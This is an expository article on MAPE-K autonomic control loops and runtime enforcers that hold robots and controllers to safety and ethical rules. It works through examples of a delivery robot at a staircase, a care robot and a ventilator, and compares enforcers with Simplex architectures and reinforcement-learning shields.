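# MAPE-K control loops as enforcers around autonomous systems

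## Autonomic computing and the MAPE-K loop

A MAPE-K loop is a design for software that manages other software. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. One program monitors a running system, works out whether anything needs to change, chooses the steps and carries them out, and all four activities use the same store of knowledge. IBM developed the design for corporate computing in the early 2000s, as part of a programme it called autonomic computing, which aimed to make computers manage themselves.

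Researchers have since put the loop around autonomous systems, such as care robots, to hold them to safety, legal or ethical rules. A program that does this is called an enforcer. It has the same parts as IBM's original manager, and the questions IBM left unanswered apply to it too.

### The problem IBM set out to solve

Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, presented the idea of autonomic computing on 8 March 2001 in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard. IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing*, published that October, argued that the difficulty was now managing the complexity produced by decades of Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip), rather than keeping up with that growth. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described applications with tens of millions of lines of code, which skilled people had to install,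 configure and tune, and which companies were now connecting to one another and to the internet. Designers could no longer foresee how all the pieces would interact, so problems appeared while the systems were running.

Ganek and Corbi's *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003) supports the complaint with figures. Companies spent a third to a half of their computing budgets preventing crashes or recovering from them, and administration made up 60 to 75 percent of the cost of owning a database. Operator error caused about 40 percent of outages, which the paper attributes to systems too complicated to understand and operators who had seconds to decide. Some of these figures come from market analysts, and IBM had products to sell, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the general picture is plausible.

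IBM took both its remedy and the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. A computing system would likewise handle its own routine upkeep. IBM divided that upkeep into self-configuration (new components fit themselves in), self-optimisation (the system keeps tuning its own performance), self-healing (it finds and repairs faults) and self-protection (it defends itself against attacks and cascading failures). Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who launched the project in the company's server group, told an audience in 2001 that by autonomic computing he didn't mean "any far out AI project", and Kephart and Chess believed the goal could be reached without fully solving the problem of artificial intelligence.

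### A manager and the thing it manages

Kephart and Chess proposed building such systems from units called autonomic elements, each of which pairs an autonomic manager with one or more managed elements. A managed element is much like a component of an ordinary system, such as a processor, a printer, a database, or a large piece of legacy software. The new part is the manager, which monitors the managed element and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, and makes and carries out plans, so that a person no longer has to supervise the element directly. IBM also calls the managed element a "managed resource"; the term "managed system" covers both.

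In Kephart and Chess's scheme, humans supply the policies, which are the goals and constraints that govern the system's actions, and the autonomic managers work out the details.

On 4 April 2003, IBM announced a blueprint for building systems this way, free of charge and without royalties (IBM, 2003). Later work cites the document as *An Architectural Blueprint for Autonomic Computing*. A company spokesman told IT World Canada that it covered how to build autonomic functions into individual products and how to build managers for a whole environment, in a form that would work across the industry. Working across the industry was important because a typical customer ran equipment from many vendors.

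### What each step takes in and passes on

A 2001 IBM white paper, which Ganek and Corbi reproduce in part, drew the control loop with only three activities around a resource: measure, decide and control. The later version splits "decide" into finding out what is wrong and choosing what to do about it. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a lecture by the programme's director of strategy and technology, specified what each function passes to the next.

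| Function | Takes in | What it does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Events and state readings from the managed system | Collects details and organises them into a situation worth analysing | A symptom |
| Analyse | The symptom | Determines whether something has to change | A type of change |
| Plan | The type of change | Creates a plan, or selects one that already exists | A plan |
| Execute | The plan | Performs the steps | Commands to the managed system |

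"Symptom" here has its dictionary meaning of something that indicates the existence of something else. A single log entry is seldom enough, so the monitor function usually has to correlate several events before it can report a symptom.

The K stands for knowledge, the information that the four functions share. It consists of policies, configuration data, descriptions of known symptoms, and records of dependencies between components. An administrator can load it into a manager as configuration, or the manager can request it from a service that several managers use. In an enforcer, the knowledge base may also hold a runtime model, a machine-readable description of the system and its rules that stays current while the system runs.

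### Touchpoints

In the data centres of 2003, every product had its own way of reporting its state and accepting commands, through some mixture of log files, configuration files, commands, events and programming interfaces. IBM introduced the touchpoint, a layer of software on the managed system that gives the manager a uniform interface to all of these. The touchpoint's sensor, which other writers call a probe, lets the manager read the system's state, and its effector lets the manager change it.

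Telford gave the sensor and effector sides two styles of interaction each. On the sensor side, the manager can poll for a detail it wants, or the managed system can send an unsolicited notification. On the effector side, the manager can issue a command, or the managed system can request something it needs. The style determines who starts an exchange, which matters because a manager that only polls will miss whatever happens between two polls.

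When IBM began, uniform touchpoints were still a goal, and Ganek and Corbi acknowledged that no accepted standard for sensors and effectors existed. By 2004 IBM had submitted a common format for event records to OASIS, a standards body. Each record identified a situation, the component that reported it, and the component it affected. IBM also offered an adapter that translated logs from older products into the new format.

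The touchpoint also limits what a manager can do. However good its analysis, a manager cannot react to a state that no sensor exposes or make a correction that no effector supports.

### The forms a policy can take

In *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (2004), White, Hanson and colleagues described a policy as a representation, in a standard form, of desired behaviour or constraints on behaviour. They allowed for at least three kinds of policy.

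An action policy has the form "if this condition holds, do that". In their example, the manager increases the processor share by 5 percent if response time exceeds 2 seconds. The manager only has to measure the condition and perform the action, but whoever writes the rule has to know that more processor time will help.

A goal policy specifies a condition to reach, such as a response time of no more than 2 seconds, without specifying how to reach it. The policy's author no longer needs to know how the managed system works inside. That knowledge must instead be available to the manager, as a model or planner good enough to turn the goal into actions.

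A utility function ranks the possible states of the system, usually by assigning each state *s* a number *U(s)*, and the manager looks for the reachable state with the highest value. A goal, as Kephart (2005) explained in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, sorts states only into desirable and undesirable. A manager with a utility function can trade one aim against another, such as speed against cost, whereas a manager with conflicting goals can only report that it cannot satisfy them all. However, people find utility functions difficult and awkward to write, and Kephart thought they would not be truly useful until there were better tools for eliciting people's preferences.

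Most safety rules look like goals in this scheme, since they divide acceptable states from unacceptable ones. Kephart mentioned an early example, an offering from Cisco and IBM that provided some of the machinery for checking computers against security policy and blocking network access for those that failed. He also reported that a team at IBM's Almaden laboratory had watched system administrators at work and found that, in practice, even a rule as plain as "update the operating system's patches every four months" had justified exceptions. Administrators might have reason to wait if they doubted software compatibility or if a system was too busy to take down.

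In Telford's account, a policy in IBM's policy language had four parts: its scope, the precondition for applying it, its business value, and the decision, which could be an action or a goal. One sample policy covers servers of a certain type. If an application stops while a particular service is still running, and the policy's business value of 10 justifies it, the manager restarts the application.

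### A missing file, step by step

*Autonomic Computing in Action* (Telford, 2004), a second lecture from the same day, follows one fault through the whole loop. The managed system is WebSphere Application Server (WAS), IBM's software for running Java business applications.

Before the loop can handle a fault, someone has to fill the knowledge base. It needs a description of the server's touchpoint, which here has one sensor (the server can send events) and two effectors (check a path and configure a path). It also needs a symptom entry that links the situation "dependency not met" to a treatable cause, "path configured wrong", and to an action, "configure path". Finally, it needs a policy, which here sets a goal of 99.5 percent availability between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. and gives that goal a business value of 100.

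1. The server sends an event. The record names the component, WAS, and the situation, a dependency not met, and adds a detail: an EAR file is missing. (An EAR file is the archive in which a Java business application ships.)
2. The monitor function receives the event, compares it with the symptom entries, finds a match and passes the symptom on.
3. The analyse function works through a decision tree to the treatable cause, a wrongly configured path, and selects the corrective action.
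4. The plan function turns that action into an ordered sequence: check the path, then configure the path to the EAR file.
5. The execute function performs the sequence through the server's two effectors.

If the repair worked, the server finds its file and sends no more events of this kind. Otherwise, the next event starts another pass through the loop.

The loop does little reasoning here. When the server reports a missing file, the manager diagnoses a wrong path because a person had already recorded that cause for that event. If an administrator had deleted the file instead, the same event would match the same symptom and lead to the same repair, which would fail unless the path check happened to reveal the difference. The lecture also doesn't show how the availability goal affects the choice of repair; the symptom entry alone seems to determine it. Telford titled the slide a vision of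 self-healing and gave no figures on how often such repairs succeeded.

### Inside or outside the application

Software engineers call this arrangement external adaptation, because the logic that adjusts the system sits in a separate manager. With internal adaptation, programmers mix that logic into the application, in its error handling, tuning routines or learned behavior.

IBM had a commercial reason to start with an external manager. Ganek and Corbi wanted customers to gain self-management without discarding their existing systems, and an external manager can be added to those systems later. Kephart and Chess also expected designers to gradually attach more capable managers to existing elements. They allowed for changes to the managed element that would let the manager monitor and control it.

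Kephart and Chess wrote that the distinction between manager and managed element might in time become merely conceptual, or "melt away" altogether and leave integrated units with few constraints on their internal structure. The outside manager was a practical way to begin, and presenting it as a safeguard is a stronger claim than they made.

Kephart gave an example of what can go wrong when control logic is built into the component it manages. A self-optimising database may try to answer as many queries as possible per unit of time, although the business that owns it values some queries much more than others. The optimisation works as its programmers intended, but it has a built-in assumption that all queries matter equally. If the database has only a limited interface for setting goals, an outside manager can do little to correct that assumption.

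### Managers above managers

An autonomic manager can have its own sensor and effector, through which a higher-level manager can treat it as a managed resource. Telford distinguished touchpoint managers, which work directly on a resource, from orchestrating managers, which manage other managers. An orchestrating manager translates business goals into objectives and passes them to the managers below it. In Telford's storage example, the policies run from broad to narrow: complete 95 percent of reads for the most valued transactions in under 10 milliseconds, recover within 15 minutes, and synchronise log files every 5 minutes.

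White and colleagues require an element that receives conflicting requests from two managers to resolve the conflict itself, optionally with help from other elements. The element must also refuse any new policy that would make it break its existing agreements. A manager that issues a directive may expect the element to carry it out but may not assume that it will. This is sensible for cooperating parts of a data centre, because each part has the best information about its own commitments. It is a poor fit for enforcement, where the managed system must not be able to refuse.

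### What the architecture leaves open

MAPE-K names four functions, a shared store of knowledge and the interfaces between them, but does not prescribe how each function should work. White and colleagues stated explicitly that they specified external interfaces and behaviours and imposed no requirements on a component's internal structure.

Another of Telford's examples shows that the same boxes can be filled quite differently. To protect a website from sudden surges in traffic, IBM researchers used a forecaster for analysis, a performance model for planning, and a controller that added servers before the predicted load arrived and removed them afterwards. Their system had no symptom database. Kephart described work by Littman and colleagues that went further and trained a program to repair networks by trial and error, without producing a diagnosis.

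Knowing that a system "uses MAPE-K" tells you very little about how well it works. Kephart's survey, written four years into the programme, reads largely as a list of what designers still had to supply. Managers needed rules, possibly a great many, to turn events into symptoms. They also needed models that predict what an action will do and that keep adjusting as the system changes. Planners had to handle actions whose effects nobody fully knew. Conflicts could also be hard to detect. For example, one part of a database's manager may determine that queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory, while another determines that a backup must start at once and run at high priority. Because the two parts express these needs in different terms, neither can easily determine whether there are enough resources for both.

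The architecture also sets no deadline for a pass round the loop and does not guarantee that a plan will bring the system back to its goal. White and colleagues noted that combining self-managing components does not guarantee a self-managing whole. Kephart and Chess warned that when several elements learn at once, each changes the conditions the others are learning from, and no theorem guarantees that they will settle. Kephart added that the field largely lacked benchmarks for self-healing and self-protection, which left few ways to test for properties that nobody could prove.

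Kephart and Chess's warning about goals is the one most relevant to enforcers. They expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake people make in specifying what they want. An attacker who altered a high-level policy would gain the same leverage. Kephart and Chess therefore asked for systems that behave reasonably even when their goals are wrong, by giving doubtful goals extra validation and, where that fails, by falling back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". They did not say who would write those notions down, or in what form.

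## What makes an autonomic manager an enforcer

An autonomic manager can enforce rules on a system only if someone has defined which states are acceptable and what the manager must do when the system leaves them. Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra define both formally in *A component framework for the runtime enforcement of safety properties* (2023), which presents their Runtime Safety Enforcement (RSE) framework. They had already wrapped an autonomic manager around a system in *A Runtime Safety Enforcement Approach by Monitoring and Adaptation* (2021), but without the formal definitions.

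One example illustrates all of these definitions. A delivery robot rolls at 1 metre per second along a corridor that ends in a descending staircase. The rule is that it must never come within half a metre of the top step.

### Safe, unsafe and violating states

Bonfanti and colleagues describe a state, σ, as a list of values for everything relevant about the system and its surroundings. Σ is the set of all possible states. For the robot, one value is enough to begin with: its distance from the top step. The rules form a set A of safety assertions, which are statements that ought to hold at all times. The assertions mark out three regions of Σ:

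- A(Σ), the safe region, contains the states in which the assertions are sure to hold.
- Σ \ A(Σ), the unsafe region, contains every other state, so the assertions might fail there.
- ¬A(Σ), the violation region, contains the states in which the assertions do fail.

The violation region lies inside the unsafe region, so a system can be unsafe before it has broken any rule. Suppose a robot breaks a rule when its distance falls below 0.5 metres. The enforcer reads that distance twice a second, and the robot needs 0.5 metres to brake. In the worst case, the robot rolls 0.5 metres before the next reading and another 0.5 metres while braking, so a careful designer ends the safe region at 1.5 metres.

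The result depends on which values the designer puts into σ. A robot parked at 1.2 metres is in no danger, but it counts as unsafe here because the state includes distance but not speed. Adding speed would make the safe region fit the real danger better, but the region would be harder to work out.

In an operational change δ, the system processes an input I and produces an output O. A step from one state to the next is a triple (σ, δ, σ′), where σ is the state before the change and σ′ is the state after it.

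- Safe step: σ ∈ A(Σ) and σ′ ∈ A(Σ).
- Unsafe step: σ ∈ A(Σ) and σ′ ∈ Σ \ A(Σ).

A safe step starts and ends in the safe region, and an unsafe step starts inside it and ends outside. For example, the robot takes a safe step when it rolls from 2.4 metres to 1.9, and an unsafe step when it rolls on from 1.9 to 1.4.

### The definition of an enforcer

RSE's enforcer, E, is a software component that steers the system so that the assertions hold. Formally:

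If the step (σ, δ, σ′) is unsafe, E applies a change E(δ) that takes the system from σ′ to a state σ″ in A(Σ).

When the system moves from a safe state to an unsafe one, the enforcer changes the system's next actions and returns it to a safe state. For example, when the robot is 1.4 metres from the stairs, the enforcer makes it brake and back away until it is at least 1.5 metres from them.

The formula has only one step for the return, but a real robot needs several commands to brake and reverse. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer for a care robot on RSE's pattern and allow a sequence of corrective actions. Neither definition sets a time limit on the return.

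A bigger gap in RSE's definition is that it covers what happens after an unsafe step but doesn't restrict what the enforcer does the rest of the time. A program that kept the robot in its charging dock all day would satisfy it. *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) rules this out with two conditions. Soundness means that the enforcer's output satisfies the property. Transparency means that the enforcer changes nothing if the property would hold without a change. The charging dock program is sound but not transparent.

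Bonfanti and colleagues clearly want transparency too, because when they evaluated RSE, they set out to show that the enforcer leaves the system's behaviour unaltered when no intervention is necessary. Their definition omits this condition but should include it, since an enforcer that interferes with everything would be useless.

### Three ways to intervene

RSE supports two forms of black-box enforcement, which need no access to the system's internal state, and one form of grey-box enforcement, which reads selected parts of it.

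Input sanitisation protects the system from its surroundings by having the enforcer check every input before the system receives it. If an input I would take the system from σ to a state σ′ outside the safe region, the enforcer can either block the change, so that the system stays in σ, or replace the input with I′ = E(I), chosen so that (σ, δ(I′), σ″) is a safe step. For example, if a dispatcher sends the robot a destination at the bottom of the stairs, the enforcer discards the request or sends the robot to the lift instead.

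Output sanitisation protects the surroundings from the system. The enforcer blocks an output O or replaces it with O′ = E(O). In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), an enforcer transforms the stream of output events from an adaptive cruise controller, which regulates a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, so that the stream satisfies a safety requirement. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average.

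Blocking works well for a program that waits for requests, because the program stays in the same state if nothing reaches it, but a rolling robot keeps moving. Suppose the navigation software issues another "forward" command at 1.9 metres and the enforcer replaces it with "stop". The robot needs half a metre to brake, so it comes to rest at 1.4 metres, in the unsafe region. To prevent this, the enforcer has to look two steps ahead and brake at 2.4 metres, even though the next step alone would still be safe.

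Some rules also connect an input to an output, for example "no forward command while the edge sensor detects a drop". Neither an output filter nor an input filter can apply this rule alone, because the first has no access to the sensor reading and the second runs before the command exists. Pinisetty and colleagues point out that two separate one-way enforcers can't handle such rules, and they use a single enforcer that edits the inputs first and then uses the edited inputs to edit the outputs. RSE's output check can do something similar if its runtime model includes the relevant part of the surroundings.

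Grey-box enforcement is where the MAPE-K loop comes in. The enforcer watches state changes through probes and corrects behaviour through effectors. The formula is:

When a state change (σ, δ, σ′) takes the system to a state σ′ in Σ but outside A(Σ), the enforcer E changes the system's behaviour to δ′ so that the next step, (σ′, δ′, σ″), is safe.

The wording here is a slip, because RSE's definition requires a safe step to start in a safe state, and σ′ is unsafe. The general definition of the enforcer is worded correctly and requires only that σ″ be safe.

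### Before the unsafe step or after it

The important difference between the schemes is where the corrected step begins. In sanitisation it begins at σ, so the system never reaches the unsafe state σ′, whereas in grey-box enforcement it begins at σ′, after the system has entered the unsafe region, and the enforcer brings the system back.

Whether this is a serious weakness depends on the margin between "unsafe" and "violating". The robot has a metre of margin, so when the enforcer finds it at 1.4 metres, the robot brakes to 0.9 metres without breaking the half-metre rule. If the designer had set the boundary of the safe region at 0.5 metres, the same enforcer would react only after the robot had broken the rule. RSE's definitions allow both designs, since σ′ may be any state outside A(Σ), including one in the violation region.

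The same point affects whether the technique should be called enforcement. Falcone, Mariani and colleagues (2018), in *Runtime Failure Prevention and Reaction*, distinguish runtime enforcement, which can prevent bad behaviour, from healing, which detects bad behaviour and reacts to it, for instance by returning the system to a correct state. Bonfanti and colleagues class their work as enforcement because it counters incorrect behaviour before it happens, though they admit that the boundary isn't always well defined. Their description is right for sanitisation, but it fits the grey-box scheme only if there is a margin and the enforcer acts within it. Otherwise the scheme is a form of healing, which can't help a robot that has already fallen down the stairs, because the enforcer has no way to return it to safety.

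A grey-box enforcer may let the system become unsafe before correcting it because many dangers don't come from the system's inputs or outputs. If the robot skids on a wet floor or someone bumps into it, no command was wrong, so a sanitiser has nothing to filter. The enforcer can still detect that the distance is shrinking. RSE can also combine the schemes by having the sanitiser store the inputs and outputs in the knowledge base and the loop make any further corrections.

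### Other programs at the same staircase

Several other kinds of software watch a system and either influence it or only assess it. The table shows what each would do as the robot nears the stairs.

| Program | What it does near the stairs | What determines the robot's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-tuning manager | Compares routes and speeds, and picks the one that delivers the most parcels per hour | The performance target |
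| Runtime verification monitor | Reports that the robot has broken the rule | The robot's own controller, as before |
| Simplex architecture | Hands the wheels to a simple controller that brakes and backs away | The backup controller, until the robot is clear |
| Shield in reinforcement learning | Takes "forward" off the list of actions the learner may choose | The learner, choosing among the remaining actions |
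| Grey-box enforcer | Orders the robot to stop and back away | The enforcer's order, which the robot's own controller carries out |

A performance-tuning manager is the kind most similar to an enforcer, because it can have the same four functions, probes and effectors. It can always bring the system closer to its target, so it always has something to improve. An enforcer does nothing while the system stays in the safe region, whether a delivery takes two minutes or ten. Tuning managers may contain safety checks too. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) proposes a loop in which a component checks after each adaptation that the system is still in a safe state. That check covers changes made by the manager, whereas an enforcer corrects changes that come from the managed system.

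*Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) describes runtime verification as analysing a single execution of a system, whereas model checking and theorem proving try to cover every possible execution. Leucker writes that runtime verification only detects whether a property holds, and typically doesn't change the program's execution when it finds a violation. He proposes a larger pattern, runtime reflection, which adds diagnosis and recovery layers on top of the monitors and looks a lot like MAPE-K. Bartocci and colleagues note that some researchers use "monitoring" for something that interacts with the system and "verification" for something passive, but that the field hasn't agreed on either term. Because the terms vary, it is safer to ask whether a given tool can change what the system does.

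The Simplex architecture can change a system's behaviour, but only by switching controllers. It pairs a high-performance controller whose safety can't be guaranteed with a simple, safe one, and a monitor decides which is in charge. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them while the systems ran. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can only switch to the safe controller when the other controller's actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switch back when the system is safe and stable.

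A Simplex monitor therefore can't adjust an individual command or make the navigation software choose a different route, but its correction doesn't depend on the software that caused the problem. A grey-box enforcer that uses the robot's own controller to back away needs that controller to be working. If the controller has crashed, Simplex can still save the robot, but the enforcer can do so only if one of its effectors cuts the power.

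The hard part of Simplex is deciding when to switch. The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still rescue the system, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic is only as good as the description of the region from which the backup can recover. For the delivery robot at full speed, that region ends 1 metre from the stairs. The robot breaks the rule if the monitor switches later than that, and the slow controller does most of the driving if it switches much earlier.

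Simplex and enforcement also overlap. A handover that returns the robot to the safe region satisfies RSE's definition of an enforcer, with the switch as the only effector. Under the heading of runtime enforcement, Bonfanti and colleagues discuss SOTER, a drone-programming framework that switches to a safe controller in case of danger. Newer versions of Simplex do more than switch controllers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex controller to avoid unnecessary handovers, and proposes another in which the safe and machine-learned parts cooperate on perception.

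Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many of the early trials can be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a compact definition. The learner's policy π picks an action π(s) in each state s, and the shield ∇ assigns to each state a set ∇(s) of allowed actions. The shielded policy π∇ picks only allowed actions, and it also obeys this condition:

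If π(s) ∈ ∇(s), then π∇(s) = π(s).

If the learner's choice is allowed, it stands. This requirement is transparency, which is part of the definition here.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which act before the learner chooses, from post-shields, which act afterwards. The pre-shield at the staircase removes "forward" from the learner's options. A post-shield would let the learner pick "forward" and then substitute "stop", which is output sanitisation. Shields also deal with the braking problem, because those built by formal verification block any action that would lead to a bad state within finitely many steps (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025). The recovery policy is probably this field's closest equivalent to grey-box enforcement. It learns to step in when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state (*Deep Reinforcement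 Learning*, 2026).

A shield is distinctive because it affects the program behind it. A learner that trains under a shield learns from the actions the shield lets through. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded learners in a grid world with lava earned high rewards early and committed few violations, while an unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. According to the survey, the opposite risk is that a learner may become too cautious because it never experiences parts of its world. A delivery robot that kept learning under an enforcer could be affected in the same ways, and RSE's definitions don't cover that case.

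### The robot's own adaptation

De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer monitors only the ethically relevant part of the care robot's state. When a rule applies, the enforcer sends an obligation (the action that the rule requires) to the robot's behaviour manager, which plans and dispatches tasks. The behaviour manager then runs that action instead of what it had planned. De Sanctis and colleagues state that the enforcer is not the robot's primary means of adaptation. The robot still handles optimisation, fault recovery and replanning itself, by machine learning or any other method. This separation lets people change the rules without changing the robot's own logic.

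The delivery robot's adaptation logic would handle finding a route, dodging a trolley and saving battery power. The enforcer has no information about parcels, so when it backs the robot away from the stairs, the robot's planner has to find another way to the customer.

This creates a problem that De Sanctis and colleagues don't discuss. If the planner has no information about why the robot stopped, it may choose the same route again. The enforcer then backs the robot up, the planner sends it forward, and they can repeat this until the battery is empty. Every step would satisfy the definition of an enforcer, but the robot would not deliver its parcel. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* mentions a related fault, chattering, as a drawback of safety filters. The obvious remedy is to give the planner the rule, or at least notify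 it that the enforcer intervened, but then the robot's logic does have to change when the rules do.

### When the rule and the goal agree

The claim that the enforcer isn't the main means of adaptation is easier to accept when the rule and the robot's goal conflict than when they require the same behavior, as they often do. For example, a robot can't deliver its parcel if it falls down the stairs, so avoiding them is part of the planner's task as well as the enforcer's rule.

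Suppose the planner always stops the robot at 1.8 metres. The robot never makes an unsafe step, so the enforcer never acts. It would make a difference only if the planner failed. RSE's ventilator is similar. It already switches to controlled breathing when a patient stops breathing unaided, and the enforcer orders the same switch in case the ventilator's controller has missed it. In both cases the enforcer is a backup, and the claim holds.

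Calling the autonomic manager an enforcer is harder to defend for some of the care robot's rules. One rule requires the robot to deliver the meal if the patient is ready to eat at mealtime, but delivering meals on time is already part of the robot's mission. De Sanctis and colleagues define the acceptable region as the states in which no rule applies, so the robot leaves that region when the patient is ready to eat at mealtime, even though nothing has gone wrong. The enforcer then orders the delivery whether or not the robot was about to make it.

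A simple test of the claim is to remove the enforcer and see whether the robot still delivers the meal. If it does, the enforcer's order was redundant; otherwise, the enforcer has been running that part of the mission and is the main mechanism for this task, whatever its designers call it. The published demonstration on a humanoid robot suggests the second reading, because the enforcer can trigger the module that displays the next exercise, and De Sanctis and colleagues describe displaying the exercise as part of the robot's main mission.

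Redundant orders aren't always harmless. Setting a ventilator to the same mode twice changes nothing, but delivering a meal twice gives a diabetic patient two meals. The behaviour manager drops its earlier plans when an obligation arrives, so it would probably avoid delivering two meals if the planned delivery hadn't started.

The rule could instead apply only if the patient is ready and no delivery is planned or under way. The enforcer would then act on a failure, as in RSE's definition, and leave ordinary deliveries to the robot. But it would need a probe that exposes the robot's planned tasks as well as the patient's state.

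## Connecting the enforcer to the system

An enforcer with correct rules can still do the wrong thing if its readings are old or false, or if the system doesn't carry out its commands. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer for the care robot, SLEEC@run.time, has the parts that most enforcers need to connect to a system. The name refers to the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules it applies.

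### From a glucose reading to a snack

Suppose a patient with diabetes asks the care robot for food at three in the afternoon. Outside mealtimes, the rules normally require the robot to explain why the patient has to wait. If the patient's glucose is low, however, the robot has to give an approved snack and inform the nurse. The patient wears a smartwatch that sends glucose data to the robot, and in De Sanctis and colleagues' architecture a low reading would travel as follows:

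1. The probe module gets the reading from the robot, through an interface that the robot offers. The enforcer has no sensors of its own.
2. The condition processor turns the number into a condition that is either true or false, in this case "the user has a low glucose level".
3. The changed condition triggers a round of rule evaluation, which produces two obligations: give the snack and inform the nurse.
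4. The obligation processor turns each obligation into tasks that the robot can perform, such as fetching the snack, driving to the patient and offering it.
5. The effector module passes the tasks to the robot's behaviour manager, which runs them in place of what it had planned. The robot's own software drives the motors.

Steps 2 and 4 are needed to translate between the rules and the machine, which have different vocabularies. *MORPH* (Braberman, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2015), a reference architecture for self-adapting systems, puts a translation layer in the same place. In its drone example, this layer converts a continuous battery level into a single "battery depleted" event.

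Someone has to choose the thresholds for terms such as "low" and "depleted". In the care robot's published rule model, for example, a room is too warm at 26 degrees Celsius. Whoever sets that threshold is partly writing the rule, because changing it changes what the robot does even if the rule's wording stays the same.

The translations are also the least reusable part of an enforcer. Bonfanti and colleagues offer their RSE framework as ready-made components, but developers still have to write the parts that connect it to each new system. Even an enforcer that sits outside a system can require a good deal of work on the system itself. To demonstrate SLEEC@run.time on a humanoid robot, De Sanctis and colleagues combined the robot's built-in abilities into modules, one per obligation, that outside software could trigger.

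### Keeping the model in step with the system

The enforcer applies its rules to a runtime model. The causal connection keeps the values recorded in that model consistent with the real system and its surroundings. Bonfanti and colleagues accept some discrepancy, as long as it doesn't invalidate the enforcer's decisions. The model may receive an update late, or a recorded value may be slightly off.

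How much discrepancy is acceptable depends on the safety margin. The delivery robot from the earlier example moves at 1 metre per second, must stay half a metre from the stairs and needs half a metre to brake. The safe region has to end at a distance *b* from the stairs:

*b* = *r* + *d* + *v*(*T* + *τ*) + *ε*

Here *r* is the distance in the rule, *d* the braking distance, *v* the speed, *T* the time between readings, *τ* the time that readings and commands spend in transit, and *ε* the largest error of the distance sensor. With two readings a second and an otherwise perfect connection, *b* is 1.5 metres, as before. A transit time of 0.1 seconds and a sensor error of 10 centimetres raise *b* to 1.7 metres. The robot can tolerate a worse connection, but it can then use less of the corridor.

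For a true-or-false condition, a small error matters only near the threshold. If the room thermometer can be half a degree off, the "too warm" condition can be wrong only between 25.5 and 26.5 degrees. In that range, noisy readings can switch the condition back and forth, and the obligations that depend on it switch too. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the condition becomes true at 26 degrees and false again only at 25. The drawback is that the condition stays true a little too long after the room cools.

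A lag does no harm if the system pauses while the enforcer runs. RSE can pause a pill dispenser until the enforcer has finished. It can't pause a ventilator, because the patient has to keep breathing, so the patient's condition may have changed by the time the enforcer's command arrives.

The model also has to record what the robot has actually done. If a patient stops exercising early, the care robot first offers encouragement, and if it has already done so, it asks what the patient would like to do. An enforcer that records "encouraged" as soon as it sends the order will move on to the question even if the robot's speaker was off. Reading the event back from the robot is safer.

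### Polling and notification

RSE's monitor polls its probes at regular intervals and starts an analysis only if a value has changed. SLEEC@run.time uses notifications instead, at least from the condition processor onwards. A changed condition triggers rule evaluation, and the components exchange conditions and obligations through channels they subscribe to.

With polling, a reading can be as old as the interval between two polls, and shortening the interval means more requests. Notification is faster and causes little traffic when little is happening, but silence may mean either that the patient's glucose is steady or that the watch's battery is flat. With polling, a missing answer shows that something is wrong. Systems that use notification can detect such failures by having each sensor regularly signal that it is working.

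The choice also depends on how urgent the matter is. *Distributed Control Loop Patterns for Managing Distributed Applications* (Al-Shishtawy, Höglund and colleagues, 2008) describes a file storage service spread over many machines. One component notifies the manager when the free space changes by a set amount, so the manager's figure can be wrong by almost that amount. Another component, which balances the load between machines, checks every few minutes which ones are fullest, because a short delay does no harm.

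MORPH has a fast channel and a slow one. If the drone reaches a location with less battery charge than its plan assumed, the software running the plan reports the failure at once. A separate, slower process estimates average energy consumption from the logs and can reveal in advance that a plan is likely to fail.

### What the system has to supply

The managed system has to expose its state, accept commands that change its behaviour, and carry them out. RSE's ventilator has six probes that report the phase of the breath, the status of the controller, the start and stop of ventilation, the current mode, and whether the patient triggered the latest change of phase. With the ventilator's two effectors, the enforcer can request a change of mode and specify the new mode, but it can't correct a wrong pressure.

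Many systems don't offer even that much. In *Autonomy Loops for Monitoring, Operational Data Analytics, Feedback, and Response*, Boito, Brandt and colleagues (2024) surveyed the prospects for MAPE-K loops in supercomputing centres and found that missing data and missing control interfaces had limited progress. They hope that successful prototypes will persuade vendors to add the interfaces.

An enforcer's model can be wrong even when every probe works correctly. RSE's pill dispenser counts a pill as taken when the patient opens and then closes its compartment, but no probe reports whether the patient swallowed it. If the patient drops the pill under the bed, the model still records it as taken. This error can also affect the next dose. When a patient takes a pill late, the enforcer skips the next one if the two would interfere, so a patient who closes the compartment late without swallowing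 the pill may miss two medicines.

A designer can look for a better substitute, such as a scale under the compartment, but a scale can't detect swallowing either. The care robot can also ask the patient, but the answer may be wrong, and a robot that asks too often is a nuisance.

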